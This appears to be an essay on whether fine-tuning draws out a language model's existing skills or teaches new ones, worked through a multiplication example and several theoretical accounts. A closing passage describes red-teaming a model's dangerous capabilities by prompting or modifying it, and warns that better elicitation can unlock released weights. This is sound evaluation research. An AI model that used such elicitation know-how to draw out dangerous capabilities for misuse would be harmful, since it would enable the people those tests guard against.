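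An output counts as an attempt at a task if aiming at that task is the best explanation of the output, whether or not the model wants anything. A practical test is that the answer should change when the problem changes and stay the same when only the wording does. Suppose a prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer, 57, is correct but isn't an attempt at addition, because the model would also give it for 24 + 34.

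When asked for 23 × 14, the base model answers 37 because it is adding. Its answer becomes 38 if 14 becomes 15, and stays the same if the question asks for "the product of 23 and 14". Both results would also fit a failed attempt at multiplication, but such an attempt should give a different answer when + replaces ×, and the model still answers 37. Its wrong answers are therefore no evidence that it can't multiply.

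With the repeated-addition prompt, the model does seem to try to multiply, and it usually succeeds. It may only be following instructions to add, but repeated addition and multiplication give the same answers on whole numbers, and Harding and Sharadin accept that a purely behavioural test can't separate capabilities that always produce the same behaviour. They would probably call this multiplication. In one of their examples, a man uses a rule of thumb to tell Ming vases from forgeries, and they think it fair to say he can detect forgeries if his rule works on every vase. By that standard, the base model could already multiply, at least by small numbers.

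The account has trouble with skills that training has completely suppressed. Suppose developers trained a model so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. Perhaps the model would still succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that some action leading to success be practically available to the model. They measure availability by the action's probability, so someone has to choose how high that probability must be.

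### How much help is allowed?

Budget-relative accounts make that decision part of the definition. Li and Liu's accessible support is an example, though they don't claim that there is a unique way to estimate it. Suppose that the base model, with no special prompt, answers 322 once in a thousand tries. Whether it can work out 23 × 14 then depends on what the user may spend:

| Budget | Chance of getting 322 |
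|---|---|
| 10 attempts | 1% |
| 1,000 attempts and a way to check them | 63% |
| One attempt with the repeated-addition prompt | 88% |
| A few thousand training examples | Nearly 100% |

Each row has a definite answer, and the question lacks one only when it doesn't specify a budget. Similarly, whether a town is within reach depends on how much time a traveller has and whether they have a car, but the town still has a definite location.

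*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds. Below the lower one, success is statistically impossible. Above the higher one, the model solves the problem reliably enough to rule out lucky guesses. Problems between the two belong to neither group, which seems sensible for a problem the model solves once in a thousand tries. But researchers still have to choose the thresholds. The lower one is supposed to be vanishingly small, and a language model gives every possible answer some probability, so they have to decide what probability is small enough.

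### A quantity instead of a yes or no

Graded accounts treat a skill's presence before fine-tuning as a matter of degree. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure how much information a model contains about a task by how much the model shortens the shortest program that can do the task.

Multiplication is an awkward case for this measure. The measure uses programs written in Python, which can already multiply. One line of code solves the task without any model, so even a model that multiplies perfectly contains almost no information about multiplication by this measure. Switching to another programming language would change every program length by at most a fixed amount, which is negligible for a program of several gigabytes but could be large compared with one line of code.

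EDL suits the example better because it measures how much a particular model has to learn from its training labels. It also changes when a model is partly prepared, as the experiment that taught a model multiplication beforehand showed. But Donoway and colleagues caution that it doesn't measure knowledge as such. A model that already shows a deep understanding of a subject would have a low EDL because it has little left to learn.

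A single number can also leave out the most useful information. Voudouris (2026) treats capabilities as dispositions, such as fragility and solubility. An engineer measures how fragile a glass is by finding the force that breaks it, not by counting how often it has broken. Similarly, a test of mathematical ability should measure how performance changes as the problems get harder. Using repeated addition, the example model gets 23 × 14 right 88% of the time, 23 × 70 about half the time and 23 × 400 about 2% of the time. If the fine-tuned model gets all three right, comparing the two models' scores is more informative than saying that the base model could or couldn't multiply.

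Having a skill to some degree is different from being unsure whether a model has it. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* proposes assigning probabilities to hypotheses about a model's abilities, while accounting for task demands and other influences on performance. A researcher might be 70% confident that the fine-tuned model follows a general procedure rather than just recalling memorised products, and there may be a definite answer that the researcher doesn't know. But when the base model gets 23 × 70 right half the time, more evidence won't give a plain yes or no about whether it already had the skill.

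### If the parts were known, is the combination new?

Multiplying whole numbers is repeated addition. The base model could already add and repeat a step when told to, so in that sense it had all the parts of multiplication.

An analogy with language gives one reason to say that the model learned nothing new. Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry", an example that Millière and Buckner (2026) use in *The Philosophy of Language Models* to explain what philosophers call systematicity. Nobody gains a skill by hearing the second sentence. Park and colleagues define a capability in a similar way. Their image generator counts as able to change an object's colour only if it can do so for every class of object it trained on, including combinations it never saw. If every combination counted as a new skill, a model that learned to apply 100 string functions in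 pairs would gain 10,000 skills at once.

On the other hand, nearly every skill is a combination of known parts if the parts are small enough. Multiplication is repeated addition, and addition is repeated counting, so a model that can count has the parts it needs to multiply. A person who knows how each chess piece moves has all the parts of a grandmaster's game. If having the parts were enough to count as having the skill, fine-tuning could teach facts but hardly ever a skill.

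Both arguments mistakenly treat each combination as a separate skill. A general ability to combine skills can be new, such as choosing the right order and keeping track of intermediate results. Researchers can check for it by multiplying the success rates of the individual steps. If a model gets each of two steps right 90% of the time, and combining them takes no further ability, it should get both right about 81% of the time. Yuan and colleagues' model reached about 90% on single string functions but stayed below 25% on pairs, so it needed something besides the functions, even if that was an ability earlier training had suppressed.

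A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete a chain of 20 steps about 1% of the time. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it will complete the chain about 82% of the time. This would look like a new skill to anyone who tested only whole chains, but the model's greater reliability at each step accounts for the whole improvement.

In the multiplication example, the base model could combine additions once it had instructions, so it may have lacked only the fact that × calls for repeated addition. Whether fine-tuning added more than this fact depends on how the trained model gets its answers. If it writes out running totals, it has learned little more than a definition. If it writes 322 straight away, it can multiply without written steps, which the base model did at most by luck. People who disagree about whether the model "could multiply" may be thinking of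 different skills, one with written steps and one without.

### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, how they use that knowledge on a particular occasion. Park and colleagues point out that a bilingual person who mostly speaks one language is still competent in the other. Millière and Buckner warn that performance can understate or overstate competence. A model may fail for reasons unrelated to the skill, or succeed because the test questions were in its training data.

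The distinction between improving performance through elicitation and adding competence through teaching is harder to apply to models than to people, partly because people have fairly clear normal conditions. A tired speaker's mistakes don't show that they lack the grammar, because the same person speaks better after a night's sleep. A model has no equivalent of being well rested, so somebody has to choose the prompt, the sampling method and even how to split the text into tokens. Harding and Sharadin treat all of these as background conditions, not parts of the model, but they regard that classification as largely conventional.

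The other is that sleep leaves a speaker's knowledge of grammar much as it was, while fine-tuning changes the weights, which is where a model's competence would have to be. Harding and Sharadin therefore count the fine-tuned model as a different model. They take success after very little fine-tuning as indirect evidence that the original model had the ability, and they suggest that the amount of computation required might measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

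### Only a matter of degree?

A sceptic could conclude that elicitation and teaching are two ends of a scale. If a gain from 100 labels counts as elicitation, it is hard to see why a gain from 101 shouldn't, and the same argument can be repeated up to a million. For their own measure, Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose one program length and one score as the limit of "superficial" training, so they report how the two trade off.

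But a distinction can be useful without a sharp boundary. Builders put railings on roofs and not on kerbs, even though no exact height makes a fall dangerous. Cases can also differ enormously. The programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed ranged from about half a kilobyte for one model to about 6 gigabytes for another, a ratio of roughly ten million. The LoRA thresholds that Donoway and colleagues report for elicitation and teaching differ by a factor of about 100.

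This reply works only if most real cases fall near one end of the scale or the other, and nobody has shown that they do. The differences also have to come from the models and not from how researchers trained them. Batch size alone can change EDL 64-fold, so a hundredfold difference is convincing only when the training recipe stays the same. A ten-million-fold difference would be hard to attribute to the recipe.

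For practical decisions, a developer can draw the boundary at what the people who might misuse the model could get it to do. Redwood Research suggests testing this with a red team that tries to get dangerous results by modifying or prompting the model. A team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than the lone terrorists it stands in for, so if the team fails, the terrorists probably would too. The developer can use that result without deciding whether the skill was "already there".

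The method is less reassuring once a developer has released the weights. No team can match the whole machine learning research community, whose techniques continue to improve. A skill that takes 100,000 labels to bring out today might take only 100 with a better technique, even though the weights haven't changed.
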